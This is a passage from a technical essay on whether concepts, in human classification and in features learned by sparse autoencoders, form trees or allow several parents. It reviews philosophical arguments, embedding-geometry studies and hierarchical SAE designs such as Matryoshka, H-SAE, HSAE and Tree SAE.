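3. Broader kinds result from ignoring more and more details of that nature, in a fixed order.

If all three are true, the kinds that a thing belongs to form a chain from narrow to broad, so any two kinds that share a member are nested.

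Muhammad Ali Khalidi agrees that natural kinds reflect real causes but argues that they can cut across each other, because different sciences study different causes in the same things. A tapeworm, for example, is both a flatworm and a parasite. Its ancestry explains much of its body plan, while its way of life explains why it has no gut. Neither category contains the other, since many flatworms are not parasites and some parasites, such as mistletoe, are not flatworms. If both categories support explanations, it is hard to see why only one should count as the tapeworm's nature.

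A defender of the thesis can reply that "parasite" is a role. That reply is harder to make about enzymes and proteins, an example Emma Tobin has used. Biochemists could once place "enzyme" under "protein", but they then discovered RNA molecules that speed up reactions as enzymes do. Most enzymes are proteins, and many proteins are not enzymes, so the categories overlap but neither contains the other. One could say that "enzyme" is a role too, because it describes what a molecule does and not what it is. But biochemistry relies on such categories throughout, and if each one that crosses another counts as a role for that reason alone, the hierarchy thesis is true by definition.

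John Dupré argues that there is no single correct way to classify living things, but many legitimate ones, and that the best choice depends on the purpose. He used whales as a test case. The common argument that whales are not fish because they are mammals assumes that nothing can be both, and ancestry does not justify that assumption. Lungfish are more closely related to whales than to tuna, so any branch of the family tree that contains all fish also contains whales. The everyday category "fish" is not a branch, and biology alone does not rule out including whales in it.

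A similar view has become influential in library science, where people have to decide which books to shelve together. Gnoli (2025), in *Is an all-purpose classification possible?*, describes it as the claim that every classification reflects a particular perspective and that none is superior to the others. Gnoli gives the example of rice and bamboo, which different disciplines group differently. A botanist puts them together because both are grasses, while a cook might put rice with potatoes.

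Classification by ancestry produces a tree for most animals, and a whale's place in that tree predicts more about it than its habitat does. But to refute the hierarchy thesis, the critics need only show that some crossing categories also support explanations, as "parasite" and "enzyme" seem to. Brian Ellis has proposed a weaker thesis, that two kinds may overlap if both belong to some broader kind. This allows whales to be both mammals and sea creatures, since all mammals and sea creatures are animals, but the result is a graph in which a kind can have several parents, not a tree.

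### How the count depends on the relation

Even if the hierarchy thesis were true, it would not settle whether the concepts in language form a single tree, because most words do not stand for natural kinds. A network that processes text also has some use for concepts like "globe" and "breakfast food", which are not natural kinds.

How often concepts have several parents depends mostly on which relations one counts. In the Omega catalogue, Joslyn and Paulson counted parents separately for each type of link. In the largest group of entries connected by membership, only 0.4% had more than one parent, compared with 3.0% for "is a" links. For subject links, which connect an entry to fields such as zoology or gastronomy, the figure was nearly 10%, although that hierarchy was only a few levels deep.

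The share of categories with several parents depends on what counts as a parent. If a parent must be the one true kind, as in Koeva and Hristov's proposal, the share is zero by design. If the narrower category only has to lie within the broader one, the share is about 2% or 3% of entries in these catalogues, plus everything that inherits from those entries. Counting subjects, uses and occasions as parents raises it further, though nobody has counted by how much for concepts in general. These figures also don't measure how often people write about such concepts, because "person" and "bombardon" each count as one entry.

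The permissive relation is the relevant one for network features, because whether one feature is a parent of another depends only on which inputs each is present on.

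## Whether features inside neural networks have several parents

Human concepts can have several parents, but a neural network's features need not be organized the same way. To find out whether they are, some researchers measure where a model represents concepts that people already know, and others look for parents among the features that SAEs learn.

### Directions for categories and subcategories

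A language model has a vector for every token in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding. It multiplies each unembedding by its final activation to compute how likely that token is to come next. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) used unembeddings to study how models represent categories and subcategories. They first applied a linear transformation that leaves the model's predictions unchanged and is meant to put concepts that can vary independently at right angles.

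Park and colleagues found that the vector for a narrow concept is the vector for a broader one plus a refinement at right angles to it. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* gives the example of "corgi", which is "dog" plus a vector for what makes a dog a corgi. Alternatives under one heading, such as breeds of dog, form the corners of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent with more corners). Park and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma model with 957 concepts from WordNet.

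The rule does not limit a concept to one parent. Let a, m, s and w be four vectors at right angles to one another, and suppose that

animal = a

mammal = a + m

sea creature = a + s

whale = a + m + s + w.

Going from "mammal" to "whale" adds s + w, which is at right angles to a + m. Going from "sea creature" to "whale" adds m + w, which is at right angles to a + s. Both links satisfy the rule, so "whale" can have two parents.

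However, the evidence for the rule is weaker than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that both results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. Simplices are also easy to find, because any four points that don't lie in a plane form a tetrahedron. In the paper's experiments, random collections of concepts formed simplices too, and after the transformation, random, untrained unembeddings had the same geometry as trained ones.

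*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method is also limited to unembeddings and to single-token concepts, so it cannot place Babe Ruth among baseball players. SAEs usually work on activations from earlier layers.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) gives better evidence that some hierarchy exists. It predicts the geometry from how often words appear near one another and checks the prediction on subtrees of WordNet. In word2vec, an older method for turning words into vectors, the leading principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most) separate the broadest branches of a subtree, and later components separate finer branches. The same pattern appears in large language models, and it does not require concept directions to be at exact right angles.

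The study used only subtrees, so it could not have found a concept with two parents. But its explanation makes such concepts plausible. If "whale" appears near words typical of mammals and of sea creatures, the statistics are compatible with both being its parents.

### Overlapping concepts as half-spaces

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, addresses overlap by describing concepts through their attributes. Each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction d and a threshold τ. An object at position v has the attribute if v·d ≥ τ, which means it lies in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A concept with several attributes is the region where their half-spaces overlap. Whales could then lie in the half-spaces for both "lives in the sea" and "feeds its young on milk", even though neither half-space contains the other.

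Xiong proves that these half-spaces produce a concept lattice. This is not evidence about language models, because formal concept analysis produces a lattice from any table of objects and attributes, including one built from random vectors and random thresholds. Evidence about language models would have to show that the lattice is the right one.

To test this, Xiong took objects from five areas of WordNet and had another language model, GPT-4o, propose attributes and decide which objects have them. Three models supplied the positions: LLaMA3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Xiong averaged each model's last hidden state over the tokens of an object's name, and then over synonyms such as "German shepherd" and "Alsatian". The direction for an attribute was

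d = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of objects with and without the attribute, Σ₊ and Σ₋ describe how each group spreads around its average, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The threshold was halfway between the two groups' averages along that direction.

One test was whether these boundaries recover the attributes. Another was whether they recover the "is a" links in WordNet. For the second, Xiong scored how far concept A lies within concept B by

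Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m)),

where the sums run over all attributes m. π_A(m) is A's average projection on the direction for m, σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and φ gives more weight to attributes that are strong in B. The score is therefore high if A has the attributes that are prominent in B. Each pair gets its own score, so a concept can lie within several others.

| Area | Objects | Attributes | F1 for attributes (%) | F1 for "is a" links (%) |
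|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 81.8–83.2 | 72.1–77.1 |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 81.7–83.2 | 57.1–71.4 |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 78.2–80.1 | 62.0–75.6 |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 69.7–71.5 | 61.8–68.3 |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 74.1–75.4 | 61.1–69.6 |

Across the three models, random directions scored 45–50% on attributes, and a simpler method based on averages scored 50–68%. On "is a" links, Xiong's method beat the simpler one in 14 of 15 combinations of model and area. The exception was Mistral on plants, where Xiong's method scored 57.1% and the simpler one 60.5%. Among LLaMA-3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, larger models did slightly better on animals, plants and food, and much better on events and cognition.

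Xiong also tested meets (the narrower concept that two concepts share) and joins (the broader concept that covers both). The method ranked candidates for 200 pairs of concepts in each area and again beat its baselines. But this result provides little evidence about overlap, because WordNet is so close to a tree that two concepts with a shared descendant are probably nested in most cases. Their meet is then the narrower of the two. Some of Xiong's examples also suggest that the operation finds similar concepts rather than shared ones. For the meet of "dog" and "wolf", it returned "dog", "hound" and "puppy", none of which is a kind of wolf.

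The attribute scores are the most useful result here because they show that a language model's activations contain separate, fairly reliable information about many crossing properties, which a concept with two parents requires. They don't show that the model uses those directions, since a classifier trained on labelled examples can often extract information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Because GPT-4o supplied the labels, the scores also partly measure agreement between language models.

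Xiong and Staab had earlier found overlapping concepts in the predictions of masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words. They used sentence templates with gaps for an object and an attribute, such as one stating that a language is the official language of a region. They filled one gap, read off the model's probabilities for the other, and combined the results from three templates. They then applied a threshold to these probabilities to get a table of objects and attributes, from which they derived a lattice.

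For regions and their languages, BERT-base had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.84, where 1 means the correct answer always came first. A baseline that compared the model's internal vectors reached only 0.34. For animals and their behaviours, the method scored only about 0.2. When Xiong and Staab classified objects into the concepts of each lattice, the best F1 scores were 0.71 for regions, 0.65 for animals and 0.61 for diseases and their symptoms. The disease score required BioBERT, a version trained on biomedical text.

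The lattice for regions contained a concept that no one had defined in advance: places where people speak both German and French, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. This concept sits below both "German-speaking" and "French-speaking". It shows that the model associates regions with their languages, but not that the model has a feature for the overlap.

### Parents among learned features

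SAEs allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare the inputs on which different features are active. The appendix to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes such a comparison for a small language model trained on children's stories. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs with 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 features. They linked a feature in one SAE to a feature in the next larger one when the two had similar enough activations on the tokens where the narrower feature was active.

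The researchers had planned to display the result as a tree, but it was often a directed acyclic graph (DAG) because some features were similar enough to several parents. They showed only the most similar parent and acknowledged that this hides part of the structure. The trees don't show which features had a second parent, and the researchers didn't report how many did. Some second parents could be near-copies of the first, since a dictionary can contain two similar features.

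Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, found similar graphs in a vision model. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with 8,192 features on small patches of images, using activations from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. For each pair of features they computed a weighted conditional probability, the share of the child's total activation that falls on patches where the parent is also active:

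C = (child's activation summed over patches where both are active) / (child's activation summed over all patches).

They linked two features if C was at least 0.75. They inspected the results and chose the lowest threshold that avoided spurious children. The graph was typically a DAG in which a feature could have several parents. They do not describe removing links that longer paths already imply, so some of these parents may really be grandparents.

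The direction of a feature for baked potatoes, taken alone, was closest to the label "Inspiron", a brand of computer. When they added the directions of all its parents, including one for potatoes, the label became sensible. This would be expected if the child's direction represents only what its parents leave out, as in the earlier formula for "whale".

Wittenmayer and colleagues checked the links with a survey, in which people rated most linked pairs as mostly or fully related. They also used GPT-5.5 to judge the direction of 1,000 links. It classed both features as coherent in 727 cases and labeled a clear parent and child in 376 of those. The direction agreed with the graph in 300 of the 376, or about 80%. Those 300 links are only 30% of the original sample, so many links join related features without a clear hierarchy.

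### More links than a forest can hold

The most detailed evidence comes from Grandien and colleagues, who set criteria for a good hierarchy of features and compared six SAE designs. By their criteria, features should be interpretable, children should be more specific than their parents, and siblings should resemble each other. On individual inputs, when a child is active, a parent should be active too, usually at least as strongly. An active parent should often have an active child, and the strengths of parent and child should rise together.

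They trained each design on encodings of images from three models: CLIP, DINOv2 (which learned from images alone) and Gemma-4 E2B. The designs were:

- TopK, the standard SAE, with 64 active features.
- ArchMSAE, the Matryoshka design with nested dictionaries.
- ActMSAE, a Matryoshka design that instead nests levels of sparsity. It reconstructs the input from the 64 strongest features, then from the 128 strongest, and so on up to all 6,144.
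- EWG-SAE, which divides the features into separate groups and penalises their activity by different amounts.
- MP-SAE, which selects features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over.
- H-SAE, which gives each top-level feature its own small dictionary of children.

H-SAE has a built-in hierarchy. For the other designs, Grandien and colleagues built one afterwards with the measure from CFM, but required a value of at least 0.9. On CLIP and DINOv2, they used 500,000 images to build the hierarchy and another 500,000 for evaluation. They left out features active on fewer than 20 images, top-level features with fewer than five descendants, and features with more than about 300 children, which were often active on nearly every image. Finally, they removed every link that a longer path already implied.

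Their counts make it possible to check whether the graphs are forests. In a forest, every feature has exactly one parent unless it is at the top. A forest with n features therefore has at most n − 1 links, and if r features are at the top it has exactly n − r. For CLIP, averaged over three training runs, the numbers are:

| SAE | Features in the graph | Top-level features | Links in a forest | Actual links |
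|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 161 | 1,959 | 3,011 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 139 | 835 | 2,641 |
| ArchMSAE | 1,012 | 84 | 928 | 1,683 |
| ActMSAE | 3,341 | 371 | 2,970 | 6,170 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 5,776 | 5,776 |

The TopK graph has 1,052 more links than a forest could have, and the ActMSAE graph has 3,200 more. Features below the top level have about 1.5 parents on average in the TopK graph and 2.1 in the ActMSAE graph. The same four designs also produce too many links for a forest on DINOv2 and Gemma-4. Redundant links to grandparents cannot explain the excess, because the researchers had already removed them.

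H-SAE's graph has exactly the number of links a forest would have because H-SAE was built with 361 top-level features and 16 children for each, which makes 5,776 links. The graph therefore provides no evidence on whether concepts have one parent. MP-SAE produced no graph on CLIP because its features rarely activate together with similar ones.

The counts don't show how many features have several parents. The extra links in the TopK graph could belong to 1,052 features with two parents each, or to fewer features with many parents. An SAE with no built-in hierarchy produced this graph, and a forest can represent it only by dropping about a third of its links.

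Most of these hierarchies are shallow. Only ActMSAE has a substantial number of features three or more levels down (1,147 on CLIP, compared with 80 for TopK). In one of its better examples, a feature for birds has a child for chickens, which has children for roosters, hens and eggs. The bird feature also has a child for angels, presumably because of their wings.

Grandien and colleagues checked whether children are more specific than their parents by measuring the similarity among the images that activate each feature. They tested the measure on ImageNet, a collection of images with a known hierarchy of labels, where it ranked the child as more specific in 94% of pairs. TopK also did well. In H-SAE, the supposed children were almost always less specific than their parents, and many had no recognisable meaning. For example, one parent represented kitchens and living rooms, but its children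 had no clear connection to either. The researchers attribute this to the poor quality of the child features, so the result doesn't show that limiting features to one parent caused the problem.

### Soft absorption

A link in these graphs means that the parent is usually active when the child is, but the parent may still be weaker than it should be. Grandien and colleagues found that a parent often stays active but weakens as its child grows stronger, which they call soft absorption.

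The earlier example with a parent direction p and a child direction c shows how this can happen. Suppose the child is present with strength s, so the activation is p + sc, and the SAE has learned c + tp as the child's direction, with t between 0 and 1. Then

p + sc = s(c + tp) + (1 − ts)p.

The reconstruction is perfect, but the parent's coefficient is 1 − ts, which falls as the child gets stronger. The dictionary is faithful when t is 0, and when t and s are both 1 the parent's coefficient is 0, which is ordinary absorption. The two coefficients sum to 1 + s(1 − t), so an L1 penalty favours a larger t. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but its loss does not discourage the mixture either, because the mixture needs no more active features than the faithful dictionary.

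Grandien and colleagues measured how often the parent is at least as strong as the child when both are active, and how closely the parent's strength follows that of its strongest child. TopK did poorly on both measures. The Matryoshka designs did better, especially ActMSAE, but still showed soft absorption. H-SAE also showed it, since H-SAE ensures that a child is active only when its parent is, but does not ensure that their strengths rise together. The average correlation was positive in every design, but each had many parents that weakened as their children strengthened.

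Ordinary absorption, even when partial, can also make the count miss parents. If a "whale" feature replaces the "sea creature" feature on inputs that make up more than 10% of the whale feature's activation, the link between them falls below the 0.9 threshold.

### What a second parent may mean

Other errors inflate the count. A feature that is active on 95% of all images will also be active on about 95% of the images that activate any unrelated feature, so it passes the test as a parent of nearly every feature. Removing features with more than about 300 children eliminates the worst cases, but not all. On Gemma-4, only 25 parents account for all 1,423 links in the TopK graph, an average of almost 60 children each, so very general features probably cause many of the second parents there. A fairer test would check whether the parent is more likely to be active when the child is active than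 it is overall.

Duplicate features are another possible explanation. If a dictionary contains two features for dogs, a feature for corgis could have both as parents. In ActMSAE on CLIP, about 1,700 features have a sibling that is active on largely the same images. These features are mostly at lower levels of the hierarchy, as are many of the parents in that graph, so duplicates could account for part of its surplus. They are a less likely explanation for TopK on CLIP, where siblings overlap very little on average.

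Even a reliable link between two features need not mean that one is a kind of the other, as with tennis rackets and tennis. CLIP and DINOv2 encode an image as a whole, so a feature for surfboards could have both "sea" and "person" as parents just because photographs of surfboards tend to include both. Wittenmayer and colleagues worked with patches to avoid this problem. The Gemma-4 graphs also come from patches and still have more links than a forest allows. However, by the layer used, a patch's activation can include information from the rest of the image. *Tree SAE* also warns against inferring parents from co-activation alone.

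Grandien and colleagues give an example in which a shared word creates the parent. In ActMSAE on CLIP, a feature for "pool" has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Swimming pools and fishing ponds are both bodies of water, but billiards is included only because "pool" is also the name of a similar game and CLIP learned from captions. If billiards also had "game" as a parent, it would count as multiple inheritance, even though no broader kind of thing includes both swimming pools and billiard tables. The link between "pool" and billiards may still describe CLIP accurately, just as "starts with S" is a real property of the token "short" in a language model.

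*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* separates direct links from indirect ones by checking whether two features still depend on each other after accounting for the rest. It applies this method to SAEs on Google's Gemma language models. The resulting graphs are sparse and stable, and many of their links join features with related meanings. Simple correlations between activations do not explain the graphs well. The graphs differ somewhat between general web text and a set of biology texts. Because this kind of dependence has no direction, the method finds related features without determining which is the parent.

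These errors could account for many of the extra links, but probably not all, since four different designs exceed the forest limit on all three encodings. It is less clear how much of the structure comes from the networks. MP-SAE reconstructed CLIP's encodings better than any other design, leaving about 6% of the variance unexplained compared with 11% to 14% for the rest, but its features formed no hierarchy. The number of parents a learned feature has therefore depends partly on the assumptions built into the SAE.

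## What a tree-structured sparsity prior permits

A tree prior limits which features can be active together. Its basic rule is that a child feature can be active only if its parent is. For example, if a tree puts "whale" under "mammal", the whale feature can be active only when the mammal feature is.

### The rule and what it leaves open

Take three features: mammal (M), sea creature (S) and whale (W). Each is either active or inactive, so without a rule there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible supports. Now suppose a tree puts W under M and leaves S on its own. The rule forbids the two supports that contain W without M, which are {W} and {S, W}. Six remain:

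| Support | An animal it would suit |
|---|---|
| none | a sparrow |
| {M} | a dog |
| {S} | a cod |
| {M, S} | a seal |
| {M, W} | none, since every whale is a sea creature |
| {M, S, W} | a whale |

The correct support for a whale, {M, S, W}, is among the six that the tree permits. But the tree also permits {M, W}, so it does not require S. If W were under S instead, the rule would require "sea creature" on every whale and leave "mammal" optional.

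How much the rule excludes depends on the shape of the tree. If a feature is inactive, everything below it must be inactive, which gives one support. If it is active, the branches below it can combine freely. The number of supports for a feature and its descendants is one plus the product of the numbers for its children's branches, and a feature without children has two. This gives 1 + 2 = 3 for M and W. S has two, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 supports in total.

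A parent with 16 children has 1 + 2¹⁶ = 65,537 permitted supports, about half of the 131,072 possible without the rule. If the same 17 features form a chain, each the parent of the next, only 18 supports are permitted. A shallow tree therefore restricts supports much less than a deep one.

### A penalty that enforces the rule

Statisticians used this rule in sparse coding long before anyone trained SAEs on language models. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, look for the code z that minimises

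½‖x − Dz‖² + λΩ(z), where Ω(z) = Σ ω_g ‖z_g‖.

The sum has one group g for each feature, made up of that feature and all its descendants. ‖z_g‖ is the length of the list of coefficients in the group, and ω_g is a positive weight. With all weights equal to one, the penalty for the three animal features is

Ω(z) = √(z_M² + z_W²) + |z_W| + |z_S|.

Penalizing the norm of a group tends to push the whole group to exactly zero, as an L1 penalty does with a single coefficient. Every group that contains M also contains W, so the penalty can remove W alone, or M and W together, but has no term that removes M and leaves W.

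The penalty for adding M to a whale shows this more directly. If z_W is 1, raising z_M from 0 to 0.1 increases the penalty by only about 0.005, whereas an L1 penalty would increase by 0.1. Once "whale" is active, even a slight improvement in reconstruction is therefore enough to activate "mammal". For "sea creature", raising z_S to 0.1 still increases the penalty by the full 0.1.

In the earlier toy example, the tree penalty Ω also discourages full absorption, which an L1 penalty favoured, but it still rewards soft absorption. If every direction has length one, the average of Ω is 0.321 for the faithful dictionary and 0.341 for the absorbing one. The average is only 0.315 for a soft-absorbing dictionary, whose child direction contains a little of the parent (t = 0.3 in the earlier formula, rescaled to length one).

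Jenatton and colleagues took the penalty from *The composite absolute penalties family for grouped and hierarchical variable selection* (2009), which used it to choose variables for statistical models. In one set of that paper's simulations, interactions between variables could enter a model only after the variables themselves. This restriction lowered the error when the interactions were weak or moderate, but an ordinary L1 penalty predicted better when they were very strong. The hierarchical penalty counts a child's coefficient in its own group and again in the group of each ancestor, which may explain the difference. It therefore suits data in which specific features are weaker than general ones.

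Jenatton and colleagues assume the tree is known in advance. When they learned a dictionary from image patches or text, they fixed the shape of the tree, and training determined where each feature went in it. Their definition also requires any two groups to be nested or disjoint, the same test given earlier for a laminar family. If W were under both M and S, the groups {M, W} and {S, W} would overlap without nesting, so the definition would exclude them.

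### Ordering features without a tree

Most recent designs for language models have to learn the links as well as the features, but the Matryoshka design has no links. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* used five nested groups in its largest experiment, from the first 2,048 features up to the full dictionary of 65,536. General features tend to end up in the smallest group and specific ones in the later groups, but nothing ties a specific feature to a particular general one, so all eight supports for M, S and W remain possible.

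Ordering alone removed most of the absorption in the spelling test. With an average of 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a similar SAE without nested groups. It also needed only one feature per first letter on average, while the other SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed the activations slightly less well, explaining 70% of their variance rather than 72%. So when an SAE with a tree has little absorption, the cause may be the ordering of its features rather than the tree.

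Three designs go further and link individual features. Shen and colleagues point out that all three allow each child only one parent, but the designs enforce the links differently.

### H-SAE: a small dictionary for each parent

H-SAE, the design in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, attaches a small SAE to each feature of an ordinary one. It processes an activation x in four steps:

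1. The top-level encoder computes a coefficient for every top-level feature and keeps the 32 largest.
2. For each of these features, a matrix maps x into a small space that belongs to that feature alone. This space has four dimensions if the feature has 16 children.
3. The feature's own small SAE computes coefficients for the children and keeps only the largest.
4. A second matrix maps the result back to the original space, and H-SAE adds it to the parent's contribution.

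The reconstruction is the sum, over the active top-level features j, of

z_j d_j + U_j SAE_j(V_j x),

where V_j and U_j are the two matrices. The small SAEs of inactive parents never run, so a child cannot contribute without its parent. This also keeps the cost low, since only 32 of the small SAEs run on any input.

The loss includes the error of the full reconstruction and, with a weight of 0.1, the error of a reconstruction from the top-level features alone. Without this second term, a top-level feature could just switch its children on and off and have no meaning of its own. Smaller terms encourage sparsity and discourage redundant top-level features.

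The researchers trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, collected from Wikipedia articles in many languages. H-SAEs reconstructed activations better than standard SAEs with the same number of top-level features. However, an H-SAE with 16 children per parent has 17 times as many features, so some improvement was likely whether or not the hierarchy was right. The researchers rely more on the argument that the children add very little computation. H-SAEs also had less absorption, and it rose more slowly as the dictionary grew.

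Another test checked whether the same features are active on the same passage in different languages. The researchers translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest features on the last token. English and French shared about 3.8 of the eight in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the standard SAE, and the H-SAE also had more overlap on the other five language pairs.

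These results are stronger evidence about the top-level features than about the tree. In the researchers' own examples, a feature for marriage has children for marriage, engagement and divorce, and one for the Bay Area has a child for Stanford. The links are useful, but divorce is not a kind of marriage and Stanford is not a kind of Bay Area. On image encodings, Grandien and colleagues found that most of H-SAE's children were less specific than their parents.

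### HSAE: links between separate dictionaries

*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces the similarly named HSAE, which trains four SAEs side by side, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features. Each SAE reconstructs the whole activation on its own. Each feature outside the smallest dictionary can have at most one parent in the next smaller dictionary, so no two parents share a child.

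The links alone place no constraint on the features, as Luo and colleagues note. They take effect through two additions to training. One is a parent-child loss,

‖f_parent(x) − Σ f_child(x)‖²,

where f is a feature's coefficient times its direction, and the sum runs over the parent's children. This loss is zero only if the children together contribute exactly what their parent does. Luo and colleagues give it a weight of 0.01. The other addition is a random swap: with a probability of 5%, the children's summed contribution replaces the parent's when the parent's SAE reconstructs an activation. Parents and children thus learn to stand in for each other. In H-SAE, by contrast, a child adds what its parent leaves out.

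Training also revises the tree every 5,000 steps, matching each feature to the parent whose encoder direction is most similar to its own. The 20% of features with the weakest matches get no parent, because Luo and colleagues expect that some features won't fit a hierarchy.

Luo and colleagues compared HSAE with separately trained SAEs that they linked by the same similarity rule after training. On layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

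| Measure | HSAE | Links added after training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the parent is active when the child is | 0.769 | 0.662 |
| Probability that the child is active when the parent is | 0.432 | 0.343 |
| Parents wrongly predicted from their children | 21.3 | 36.1 |

The last row counts the parents for which it is wrong to predict activity whenever at least one child is active. Reconstruction was almost the same in both cases. In the largest dictionary, the absorption score was about 0.08 for HSAE and 0.16 for the baseline, but in the smallest the two scores barely differed.

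The tree works better as a way of organising features than as a rule about supports. Even in HSAE, the parent was inactive in about 23% of cases where a child was active. On another model, Qwen3-4B, the parent was active in only 35% of such cases, compared with 31% for the baseline, so inferring an active parent from an active child would usually be wrong.

Luo and colleagues also varied the design. Removing the parent-child loss raised the number of wrongly predicted parents from 21.3 to 29.7, while removing the random swap raised it by only 0.9. Fixing the tree early in training raised it to 24.2, and allowing at most two children per parent raised it to 22.8.

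Forcing every feature to have a parent gave 24.0. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that a partial tree describes the activations better. They may be right, but leaving out the least similar pairs, as the partial tree does, would probably improve the score even if every feature had a true parent.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of levels may not suit concepts of varying depth. They also do not know whether the remaining mismatches between parents and children come from their method or from activations that are not hierarchical.

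### Why co-activation is not enough

Tree SAE takes a different approach, partly because the usual evidence for a link, the co-activation test described earlier, can fail. *Tree SAE* calls this test activation coverage and gives two examples of how it can fail.

In one example, a feature was active mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Activation coverage identified three children for it. Two were for more specific uses of time words, but the third was active on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature was weakly active on those words too, and the test counts any activation above zero. The other example shows the earlier problem with very general features. A feature with no recognisable meaning, active on about 20% of all tokens, had perfect coverage of many specific features.

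The researchers therefore added a reconstruction condition, which requires the parent's direction to help rebuild the child's concept. They train a linear probe to detect the inputs on which the child is active and use the probe's direction, d*, as the direction of the concept. The score for a pair is then

min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent),

where all the directions have length one. A high score requires both features to point towards the concept. The political feature scored much lower as a child of the time feature than the other two did.

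Choosing a parent by similarity of direction alone can also give the wrong link. For a feature that was active on "Monday", a feature for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe's direction slightly better than the time feature did, so direction alone would have made the prefix feature the parent. Using coverage and direction together gives better links than using either alone.

Neither test limits a feature to one parent. If the direction for "whale" combines equal parts of "mammal", "sea creature" and something specific to whales, all at right angles to one another, its cosine similarity with each of the two broader directions is about 0.58, so both could pass the tests. The limit to one parent comes from the structure the researchers chose for their SAE.

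### Tree SAE: a gate on each child

Tree SAE divides a single dictionary into two or four levels. Each feature either has one parent at a lower-numbered (more general) level or is attached to a root that places no restriction on it. After computing the coefficients, Tree SAE sets a child's coefficient to zero whenever its parent is inactive, so the support rule holds exactly on every input.

As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors of successive levels, where each reconstruction uses that level and all the levels before it. A parent has to be useful without its children, so a time feature raises the loss if it is active on political words that it does not help reconstruct. The researchers also show, in a simplified case with one parent and one child, that under this loss the parent either is aligned with the child's concept or learns the concept itself.

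With a strict gate, a child whose parent is rarely active has few chances to learn and may end up dead, meaning that it almost never activates. Tree SAE therefore moves dead children to new parents during training, at first every 3,000 steps and later less often. It gives more children to parents with a larger total reconstruction error on the inputs where they are active, choosing the allocation that maximises the smallest error per child. For example, if two parents have errors of 12 and 4 and there are four children to place, the first gets three and the second gets one, so the error per child is 4 for both parents. Halfway through training, Tree SAE moves the remaining dead features to the root, where they can activate freely.

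In a four-level Tree SAE, reallocation reduced the share of dead features to almost zero at every level. Without it, 8% of the features at the third level were dead. However, reallocation assigns children to parents according to where error remains, before the children have learned anything in their new position. A concept's parent therefore depends partly on which parents had error remaining at the time.

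The main experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, an older language model, and dictionaries of about 24,000 features. Tree SAE was about as good as the Matryoshka design on absorption and splitting, and both were clearly better than a standard TopK SAE. Tree SAE also reconstructed activations better than the other two. Sibling features were active together less than 3% of the time, so they were mostly not duplicates.

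To test the links, the researchers trained a probe for each child and checked whether the parent's and child's directions were both among the five dictionary directions that best matched the probe. Many more pairs passed in Tree SAE than in the other designs, even when the researchers ignored its built-in links and identified pairs by co-activation. But this test closely follows the condition that the training loss was meant to satisfy, so the results show that the method works as intended but don't show that the language model has the same tree.

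The researchers acknowledge that some linked pairs still fail the reconstruction condition. They also report that Tree SAE has more dead features than other designs, and they attribute this to its rigid structure. The runs with low rates in the reallocation test used an extra loss to revive dead features at every level, whereas the main models used it only at the first. The researchers doubt that better reallocation would solve the problem and suggest a softer gate, which would presumably let a child be partly active without its parent.

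### Three strengths of tree assumption

These designs all use trees but make different assumptions about the features. The weakest assumption is that a child can be active only when its parent is. A stronger one is that each parent has a private dictionary, with a fixed number of children that no other parent can use. The strongest also requires that at most one of a parent's children be active at a time.

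| Design | Child needs its parent | Private dictionary for each parent | Siblings exclude each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | no | no | no |
| HSAE | encouraged | no | no |
| Tree penalty | yes | no | no |
| Tree SAE | yes | no | no |
| HiSAE | yes | yes | no |
| H-SAE | yes | yes | yes |

*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses HiSAE, a variant of H-SAE, to find concepts such as "apple" and "red apple" in image models. HiSAE keeps the private dictionaries but allows several active children under one parent, which shows that the two stronger assumptions can be made separately.

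A private dictionary restricts a parent's children but does not by itself change which supports are possible. In H-SAE, every parent has the same number of children, however broad or narrow its concept, and 16 children may have to share four dimensions. Tree SAE does not fix the number of children per parent, and its children can point in any direction.

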